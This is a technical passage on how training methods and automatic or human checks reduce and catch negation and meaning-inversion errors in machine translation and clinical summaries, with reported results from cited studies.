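Severity weights can also be used in training, where they determine how strongly each error changes the model. Ordinary training has no such weights. It lowers the average loss over all tokens, and the loss at each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

Suppose a discharge sheet has 400 tokens, one of which is the "not" in "Do not take aspirin", and the losses on the other 399 add up to 200.

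- If the model gives "not" a probability of 50%, its loss there is 0.69 and the average over the sheet is 0.5017.
- If it gives "not" a probability of 99%, its loss there is 0.01 and the average is 0.5000.

Learning the prohibition almost perfectly lowers the average loss by 0.3%. A 1% improvement on the other tokens would lower it about three times as much. The loss also falls just as far if the model assigns more probability to "seven days" where "a week" would have worked equally well.

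A weighted loss multiplies each term by a number that reflects how much the error matters:

total loss = Σ w(error) × loss(error)

If "not" has a weight of 100 and every other token a weight of 1, learning the prohibition cuts the total by about a quarter, from 269.3 to 201.0.

### Making the wrong word less likely

Early work on negation lowered the probability of wrong words without weighting them by severity. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, trained BERT as follows:

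1. A program negated Wikipedia sentences, turning "Humans have a rational soul" into "Humans do not have a rational soul". A native speaker checked 100 of the results and judged 94 correct.
2. BERT received both sentences, with "soul" hidden in the second.
3. Training made "soul" less probable there, using the unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of "soul". The loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1.
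4. In other examples the second sentence was an unaltered copy of the first, and training kept BERT's predictions close to what they had been.

The first sentence is necessary because "soul" is wrong in the second only if the first is true. The method did poorly when the researchers left out the first sentence.

BERT's error rate on Kassner and Schütze's negated sentences, averaged over four sets of facts, fell from 9.0% to 3.9%, and its scores on ordinary sentences hardly changed. On one set, step 4 alone cut the error rate from 8.6% to 5.0%, and the full method cut it to 2.1%.

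The benefit carried over unevenly to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on items with negation rose from 65.5% to 74.5% on a small dataset, but by less than two points on two larger ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that finetuning on so much other data erased what BERT had learned. The trained model also made an inversion on an item that the original BERT had got right. Given a text saying that the Beatles and the Doors used Moog's synthesiser, it judged that they had not used Moog's instruments.

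A model that avoids the wrong word may still choose an unsuitable replacement. For "Charles Nodier did not die in ___", BERT's top answer changed from "Paris" to "vain", which is good English but doesn't name a place.

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) trained models on sentences whose polarity a program had reversed by adding or removing negations. Adding negations helped more than removing them, and doing both worked best.

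### Weighting errors that people have marked

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, combined the unlikelihood loss with severity weights. They used about 59,000 machine translations in which WMT's professional translators had marked each error. The loss for a marked span is:

−|w| × log(1 − p_span)

Here p_span is the probability of the whole span, and |w| is 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major ones. If a model assigns a 50% probability to a wrongly added "not", the loss is 0.69 when the error is minor and 3.47 when it is major.

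Treating the span as a unit lets the model learn which part of it to avoid. Suppose the model translates a phrase meaning "blessing in adversity" as "blessing in disguise", writing "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The mistake is "dis", because "guise" follows naturally from it.

Zhang and colleagues trained the model normally on the words before the first error and ignored the correct words after it, because those words continue a text the model shouldn't have written. In English-to-German translation, an automatic error score fell from 4.20 to 2.94, compared with 3.57 for ordinary finetuning on the same translations and 3.79 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. In Chinese-to-English translation, the method did about as well as DPO on this score and better on a second one.

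Much of the German gain came from ignoring the words after an error. Penalising the error spans lowered the score from 3.49 to 3.33, and also ignoring the words that followed lowered it to 2.94. Zhang and colleagues don't report a version with equal weights, so we can't tell whether weighting errors by severity helped.

### Rewards for each word

People can't mark errors in every translation a model produces during training, but an automatic detector can. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used this method:

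1. The model translates a sentence.
2. xCOMET, a metric that finds errors, marks the wrong spans as minor, major or critical.
3. A severity map turns these labels into a reward for every token.
4. Reinforcement learning makes tokens with higher rewards more probable.

Earlier work usually gave one reward to a whole sentence, which doesn't show the model which words were wrong. The translation model Tower scored 72.2 on the COMET metric for English-to-German translation after ordinary finetuning. Adding sentence-level rewards raised the score to 72.7, and token-level rewards raised it to 74.7. COMET and xCOMET come from the same family of metrics, so human judgements are better evidence. Two professional translators rated translations from the two reward methods about equally on 200 short texts. On a set with longer texts, translations from the token-level method scored 2.3 points higher on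 a 100-point scale.

Ramos and colleagues also compared severity maps, using a different model to translate from English to French:

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning, no rewards | – | – | – | – | 86.0 |
| Every error equal | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.9 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 86.0 |
| Gentle, negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.9 |
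| Gentle, positive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.2 |
| Steep, positive | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.2 |

Ramos and colleagues conclude that abrupt changes in reward destabilise training. The best map from error severity to reward gives inversions little extra weight. Compared with a correct token, a token in a critical error loses 7 points and one in a minor error loses 4, a ratio of 1.75, compared with 25 in MQM. The map also counts every token in a span, so a two-token minor error loses more points than a one-token critical error, and many inversions are one token long. A dropped "not" leaves no token to mark, so the detector has to mark a neighbouring word such as "take".

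This is weak evidence against steep weights. The test covered one model and one language pair, and it measured average quality, which could stay the same while critical errors became rarer. The maps also differ in more than how they weight severity. The gentle positive map rewards every extra word, even in a critical error, while the MQM weights never give a positive reward, so an empty translation would score as well as a perfect one.

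*M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward because automatic quality scores are too generous to fluent translations that leave out or invent content. A language model grades how completely each translation matches its source, and the grade multiplies the quality score by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. But a translation that loses only a "not" matches nearly all of its source, so it might well keep 70% of its score.

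### Larger corrections for more confident answers

Yoon and colleagues designed their training method, which requires a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer, specifically for negation. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. An unchanging copy of the model supplies the logits for the question with and without "not", and these set a target:

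target = original + β × (negated − original)

When β is 1, the target is the model's current response to the negated question. A larger β exaggerates whatever change "not" already causes. Let m be the gap between the top two logits on the original question, which is wide when the model is confident. The method uses the smallest β, from 1 up to a cap of 20, at which another token beats the original answer by at least m. Two made-up cases show how this works:

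- "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 4, so m is 6. Adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still wins. The method sets β to 2.4, which gives a target of 5.2 for "Madrid" and 11.2 for "Paris".
- "Madrid" scores 6 and "Paris" 4, so m is 2. The same shift gives 4 and 7. "Paris" already leads by more than 2, so β stays at 1.

Training then moves the model toward the target on the first token of its answer, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the original question. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B this way on 14,951 pairs of factual questions and compared three other methods. Unlikelihood training made the original answer less probable. Supervised finetuning taught the model an answer borrowed from another question of the same kind, such as a different capital. DPO taught it to prefer the borrowed answer to the original one. These are the results on five benchmarks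 that Yoon and colleagues didn't use for training, with general ability averaged over four standard tests:

| Method | Answer changed under negation | New answer in the right category | Answer diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
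| Supervised finetuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO got rid of the original answer but often replaced it with the wrong kind of thing, as BERT did with "vain". Supervised finetuning taught the model a few stock answers. On new questions from the training benchmark, answer diversity (the share of answers other than the model's most common one for that category) fell from 91% to 8%.

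A stock answer is wrong when the question excludes it. In those cases, supervised finetuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while the new method raised it to 40.2%. The new method therefore still repeated the excluded answer in about 60% of the hardest cases. It also can't help where "not" has no effect on the logits, because it works by exaggerating that effect.

These results come from one model answering questions with short answers. Whether the same training would make a translator drop fewer negations is untested.

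### Preference training for clinical summaries

In medicine, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, trained models to turn hospital notes into discharge instructions:

1. The model drafts a summary.
2. A detector flags statements that the notes don't support.
3. The model revises the flagged parts, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing or reaches a limit.
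4. DPO trains the model to prefer the revised summary to the first draft, so that it writes better drafts without needing the detector.

Clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary counted the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, they sorted them like this:

| Method | All hallucinations | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29 | 8 |
| Finetuning on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 7 |
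| Revision without a detector | 31 | 2 |
| Revision with MedCat, a detector of medical concepts | 25 | 1 |
| Revision with a language model as detector | 22 | 5 |
| Preference training on the MedCat revisions | 15 | 8 |

Preference training halved the total number of errors but left as many contradictions as before, so their share rose from 28% to 53%. The study counted contradictions separately but weighted every training pair equally, whether the revision had removed an unsupported date or a statement that reversed the notes.

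Revising each summary did reduce contradictions, even without a detector, possibly because a revising model checks its draft against the notes again, while DPO teaches the model only a general preference. However, the counts are small, and not every contradicted fact is a reversal.

Finetuning on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians draw on information outside the notes, so a model that imitates them probably learns to add facts the notes don't contain.

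### Weighting inversions or weighting severity

*MediEval* (2025) comes closest to giving harmful reversals extra weight. Its training method builds on DPO and uses pairs of statements about a patient, one that the evidence supports and one that it contradicts. An added penalty is heavier for safety-critical errors and grows with the square of the model's preference margin, so a confident mistake is penalized far more than a hesitant one.

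The methods therefore differ in what they aim at and in what makes the penalty larger:

| Method | Aimed at inversions? | What makes the penalty larger |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Yes, through negation | Higher probability of the wrong word |
| Yoon and colleagues | Yes, through negation | Confidence in the original answer |
| *MediEval* | Partly, with other misreadings of evidence | Safety-critical errors and confidence |
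| Zhang and colleagues | No | Severity label from a person |
| Ramos and colleagues | No | Severity label from xCOMET |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Less of the source preserved |
| Seethakantha and colleagues | No | No severity weighting |

None of them multiplies the loss on an inversion by the harm it could do. Zhang and colleagues' loss could do this if annotators recorded whether each error inverted the meaning, since w could then depend on both that and the error's severity. A fair test would train one copy of a model with that weight and another with equal weights, then count the inversions each makes.

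*Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) made this kind of comparison for severity in general. It trained models to choose which questions to ask a patient before making a diagnosis. Two versions differed only in whether training counted all wrong diagnoses equally or weighted them by severity. The weighting cut the rate of high-severity errors from 6.9% to 4.4% and raised accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1%, with slightly fewer questions asked. The comparison used a single random seed, so part of the difference could be luck.

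### When the detector is wrong

Severity rewards, like severity scores, are only as reliable as the labels behind them. xCOMET's error spans match human ones with an average F1 of about 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Zhang and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro mark errors in their own model's translations, only 14% of the text it marked had also been marked by people. A heavy penalty based on those labels would fall mostly on correct words.

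Part of the disagreement between language models and human annotators comes from inconsistency in the human annotations. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human annotation agreed on error spans with an F1 of at most 0.51, compared with 0.39 to 0.44 between language models and people. Both kinds of agreement were higher for major errors than for minor ones.

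Detectors do much better on negation. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a test in which a program inserted negation errors into otherwise sound English translations. The version of the metric that Ramos and colleagues used found no error in 0.2% of the translations from Chinese and 3.9% of those from Hebrew. Inserted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, but the result suggests a reward aimed at inversions could be more reliable than one aimed at severity in general.

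### Side effects of a heavy weight

A heavy weight on "not" can teach a model to add it where it doesn't belong. Suppose "not" is correct in a share q of similar sentences. Ordinary training leads the model to give it a probability of q. If only the "not" tokens carry a weight w, the loss is lowest when the probability is:

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With q at 10% and w at 25, p is 74%, so the model would usually write "Do not take" in sentences where "Take" is right nine times out of ten. This replaces one kind of inversion with the other. Giving both choices the same weight fixes the problem, so that "Take" in "Take aspirin" counts as much as "not" in the prohibition. The best value of p is then q again.

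Penalising only what a model writes also rewards it for saying less, the problem Gringras described in safety training. Developers who give inversions extra weight therefore also need to count omissions, vague wording and added negations.

Making the bad examples worse doesn't always improve training. *SeaPO* (2025) trained models to prefer good answers to answers with deliberately inserted errors. Training helped most when the bad answers had many errors, but it gave a negligible improvement when they were almost entirely wrong, probably because they were too easy to reject.

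The best-measured side effect of this training is in search. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* compared embedding models trained on ordinary question-passage pairs with models whose training also included sentences with a reversed negation, swapped roles or a changed spatial relation. The score below measures how well a model ranks its top ten results across varied search tasks.

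| Embedding model | Ordinary training | With reversed sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The extra training lowered the similarity between a sentence and its negation, but the model then separated sentences with swapped roles less clearly. The study attributes this to a conflict between two demands on a single embedding, which has to place texts on the same topic close together and texts with opposite meanings far apart. Both versions had the same training time, so some of the decline may come from the model seeing fewer ordinary examples. The decline may also be avoidable, since the work on negation-aware embeddings mentioned earlier reported no loss of general ability.

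The study recommends using embeddings only to find candidates and training a small separate model to compare each candidate with the query, token by token. Such a model, trained together with the embeddings, rejected most reversed sentences. A simpler comparison that matches each token with its closest counterpart improved search rankings but still scored reversed sentences as nearly identical to the originals.

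## Catching inversions before anyone acts on them

Training can make inversions rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so developers also check outputs before a patient, a doctor or another program acts on them. Automatic checks that take little compute usually run first, and a person reviews what they flag. Every check compares the output with a reference, so it can't catch an inversion already in the reference, such as a "don't" missing from a transcript.

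### Comparing polarity by rule

The simplest check marks each claim as affirmed or denied and compares it with the source. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a checker for hospital summaries that does this without a language model:

1. It splits the summary and the patient's record into small claims, each with an entity (such as a drug), an attribute (such as "prescribed"), a value and a time.
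2. For each claim in the summary, it finds the claim in the record with the most similar embedding.
3. It looks for negation cues such as "no", "denies", "without" and "ruled out" in both claims.
4. If the two claims share an attribute but only one of them is negated, the summary's claim fails.

The claim "antibiotics were not prescribed" would fail against a record showing three days of antibiotics. Five other rules cover things like numbers and the order of events. Embeddings handle negation poorly, which helps in step 2 because a reversed claim's embedding is still close to the original's.

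The checker accepted 82% of the claims that the record supported and caught 69.5% of the unsupported ones. The test covered 3,786 claims, and the published figures imply that the checker flagged about 1,158 of them, including about 502 that the record supported. These rates cover every kind of error, and Zeba and colleagues give no separate rate for reversed claims.

They did test the checker without the negation rule, but the comparison doesn't show how much the rule contributes. Removing a rule can only let more claims through, so the share of supported claims that the checker accepts should have stayed the same or risen. It fell from 82% to 71%, so something else must have changed between the two tests.

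A rule based on negation cues misses reversals that don't involve a cue. "Hold the kidney medicine" and "keep taking the kidney medicine" are opposite instructions, but neither contains one. A rule that treats any cue as a denial also fails on "Pneumonia was not ruled out", which contains two cues but doesn't deny anything. It would pass a summary that reads "no pneumonia" and flag a correct one that reads "possible pneumonia".

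### Asking a model whether the texts conflict

An entailment model judges whether a passage from the source supports or contradicts a claim in the output, so it doesn't need a list of cues. A language model can be prompted to make the same judgment. Either could in principle detect that "keep" reverses "hold".

Developers can ask the judge to flag only contradictions, which avoids flagging reasonable inferences that the source doesn't state. But the judge may then miss invented denials, such as the note of no joint stiffness after a consultation that never covered the joints.

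The choice of model makes a large difference to the number of flags. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared checkers that looked for any unsupported sentence in AI-written medical summaries. They set each checker's threshold to aim for the same level of safety, with no more than 15% of summaries containing an unsupported sentence that it hadn't flagged. The table shows the share of all summary sentences that each checker had to flag:

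| Text summarised | GPT-5-mini as judge | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 14% | 48% |
| Hospital stays | 14% | 61% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 24% | 40% |
| Discharge records | 23% | 74% |
| Biomedical articles | 8% | 49% |

Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model, had to flag every sentence in the two sets Bedi and colleagues tested it on. Some of GPT-5-mini's advantage may come from the test itself, because GPT-5, a model from the same family, labeled sentences as unsupported.

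A judge can misread the same negation as the writing model. The small Llama model that Seo and colleagues tested was close to chance at judging statements with an added "not". Stronger judges tend instead to object to harmless rewordings, as GPT-5.1 did with more than half of those in radiology reports.

### Translating back

Back-translation helps people check translations into languages they can't read, by translating the output back into the original language. If "Do not take aspirin" comes back as "Take aspirin", they know that something went wrong, but not whether the error was in the first translation or the back-translation.

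Back-translation can miss an inversion when the second translation hides the error in the first, which happens easily with contronyms (words with two opposite meanings). Suppose a system translates "The court enjoined the sale", meaning that the court prohibited it, with a verb that can only mean "ordered". "Enjoined" is an acceptable English translation of that verb, so the back-translation may match the original exactly. The author would then see no problem, even though readers of the translation would think the court had ordered the sale.

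Back-translation exposed the problem in the "enjoined the violence" test that The Hindu reported, where only 10 of the 109 sentences came back with the right meaning. Even some of those 10 may have been mistranslated, with the meaning reversed on the way out and restored on the way back, and only someone who reads the language can tell.

Back-translation is useful as a first screen. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to coercive control, needed test material that meant the same thing in every language. The researchers compared back-translations with the English on a few specific points, including the central demand in each text. Native speakers then examined every flagged item and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters most for catching inversions, because it can reveal errors that back-translation has hidden. The speakers found only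 differences of wording, such as a Spanish word closer to "girl" than to "young woman".

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Most checkers produce a score, and someone has to decide how low a score must be before a sentence goes to a reviewer. Bedi and colleagues' system, CARE, chooses this threshold with a method called conformal risk control, which limits how often the checker misses something:

1. GPT-5 labels every sentence in a set of summaries as supported or unsupported by its source. This is the calibration set.
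2. GPT-5-mini rates each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and CARE averages the ratings.
3. CARE flags every sentence whose average is at or below a threshold, λ. A summary counts as a miss if it contains an unsupported sentence that CARE didn't flag.
4. CARE picks the lowest λ for which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where n is the number of summaries and α is the highest acceptable miss rate.

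With 350 summaries and α at 15%, CARE allows at most 51 misses, since (51 + 1)/351 is 14.8% and (52 + 1)/351 is 15.1%. If new documents come from the same population as the calibration set, the chance that a new summary contains an unflagged unsupported sentence is then at most 15% on average. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, because a poor checker has to flag more sentences.

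In tests on five kinds of text, the miss rate was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Two clinicians also marked unsupported sentences in 46 of the documents, and CARE had flagged 73 of the 83 they marked, or 88%. That figure is less certain than a sample of 83 would suggest, because sentences that both clinicians marked are counted twice, and the published counts imply about 53 different sentences.

The guarantee does not specifically protect against inversions. Asgari and colleagues found 56 negation errors in 450 notes, so at most 12.4% of the notes contained one. A checker could miss all of these errors, catch every other unsupported sentence, and still meet a 15% target.

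Developers could instead calibrate on inversions alone with a much lower α. By the formula in step 4, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled documents even if the checker misses nothing, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999. Bedi and colleagues list weighting errors by severity as future work.

The guarantee also applies only to errors as the labels define them. To test how much this matters, Bedi and colleagues deliberately corrupted the calibration labels by marking some unsupported sentences as supported, and then measured the miss rate against the original labels. These are the results for a 15% target:

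| Calibration labels | Consultations | Hospital stays | Discharge records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2% | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| 20% of unsupported sentences mislabelled at random | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.9% |
| 50% mislabelled at random | 17.9% | 16.7% | 23.9% |
| Mislabelled where the judge was also wrong | 17.3% | 16.2% | 27.1% |

The last row is the most worrying for inversions. If the labelling model and the judge both miss the same "not", the calibration set won't show the error, and the threshold will look safer than it is. Some evidence suggests that the two models do miss the same errors. On the consultation notes, GPT-5 failed to label 19 sentences that clinicians had marked as unsupported, and GPT-5-mini gave 7 of them a perfect score for support. Calibrating on clinicians' labels would avoid this problem but costs more.

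### When most flags are false

Because inversions are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a system writes 10,000 sentences and inverts 0.43% of them, the rate of negation errors in Asgari and colleagues' notes. A detector catches 90% of inversions and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences:

- It catches 0.9 × 43, or about 39 inversions, and misses about 4.
- It raises 0.05 × 9,957, or about 498 false alarms.
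- Of its 537 flags, 39 are real, which is about 7%.

A reviewer would have to read about 14 flagged sentences to find each inversion. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the cost of an unnoticed inversion compares with the cost of a review:

| Sentences | Number | Inversions among them | Reviews per inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 537 | 39 | 14 |
| Not flagged | 9,463 | 4 | 2,200 |

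Reviewing only the flagged sentences makes sense when the harm from an inversion is between the cost of 14 reviews and the cost of 2,200. Below that range nobody should review the flags, and above it a person should read every sentence.

In the expected-loss model for the aspirin sheet, an average inversion caused about as much loss as 70 phone calls. If a review counts as the same loss as a call, reading the flagged sentences adds 537 to the loss and prevents about 2,700, while reading everything adds 10,000 and prevents about 3,000. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged about 29 sentences, so a doctor would have only one or two flags to check per note.

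Reducing false alarms helps the reviewer far more than catching the last few inversions. If the detector caught all 43, the share of flags that are real inversions would rise only from 7% to 8%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of sentences instead of 5%, the share would rise to 28%. Adding a second detector with the same error rates, and reviewing only what both flag, would raise the share to 58% and still catch 35 of the 43. The 58% and the 35 assume the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models.

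Real detectors may do much worse than this example. If a detector had the overall error rates of Zeba and colleagues' checker, it would catch about 30 inversions and raise about 1,760 false alarms, so a reviewer would read about 60 flagged sentences for each inversion it caught. False alarms were a smaller share of the flags in their test because about a quarter of the claims were unsupported.

### Do reviewers notice?

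These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every inversion they look at. If they recognise only half, they have to read 28 flagged sentences for each inversion they catch. The share they recognise depends on what information they can see.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested this with 65 physicians who didn't know Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions alongside Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. Bilingual physicians had already judged which translations conveyed the meaning and how dangerous the others were.

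All 65 physicians first made the decisions without help, then went through the same sentences again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality estimate, which converted an automatic metric's score into one of three statements, such as that the translation kept most of the meaning. The other 35 saw a back-translation by Google Translate.

The main measure gave credit for a correct decision in proportion to the physician's confidence and subtracted the same amount for a wrong one, on a scale from −100 to 100. Quality estimates raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation it barely moved, from 7.9 to 8.6. But the physicians who saw back-translations were much better at stopping dangerous errors, as these examples show:

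| Subject of the sentence | Danger of the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Two antibiotics to start | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| No drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

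The metric behind the quality estimates had rated two of the nine most dangerous translations as consistent with the original, so some physicians received false reassurance. Back-translation may also have made physicians more suspicious overall, since the group with quality estimates did better on translations that were fine. The main measure counts withholding a good translation and handing over a dangerous one as equally bad. For instructions where an error could kill, back-translation looks like the better aid, even though its overall score was lower.

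The study doesn't show how well physicians detect inversions, because Mehandru and colleagues graded danger without recording which errors reversed the meaning. The low scores for the sentence about avoiding painkillers suggest that prohibitions can be difficult even with an aid, but this is only one example. The physicians also had to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to accept a doubtful translation.

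Readers without an aid rely heavily on fluency. In a pilot study, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found that awkward translations damaged people's trust more than fluent ones with the wrong meaning. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people use such translations by asking 452 visitors to a language museum to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors read her messages in Spanish and in English translation, then chose which of two pictures showed where she had been.

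In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. The faulty translation replaced "stepped on" with "write", which matched a picture of handwritten notes on a wall. Visitors who knew some Spanish noticed awkward English but not fluent errors of meaning like this one, and those who knew no Spanish noticed neither. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the error was misleading, but the type of error did not significantly affect their confidence. Only the 36 visitors with strong Spanish noticed every kind of error.

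The stakes were low, and not all the errors were reversals. But a reversed instruction is usually fluent, so a patient who can't read the original is in much the same position as a visitor who can't read Spanish.

Flagging an error doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will correct it. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians edited AI-written summaries and changed unsupported sentences at similar rates with and without CARE's flags. The flags marked a sentence as doubtful but didn't identify what was wrong with it. When Mehandru and colleagues asked physicians about checking tools, they most often wanted a plain verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant categories of error. For an inversion, a tool could provide all three by placing the two conflicting lines side by side with a label such as "opposite meaning".
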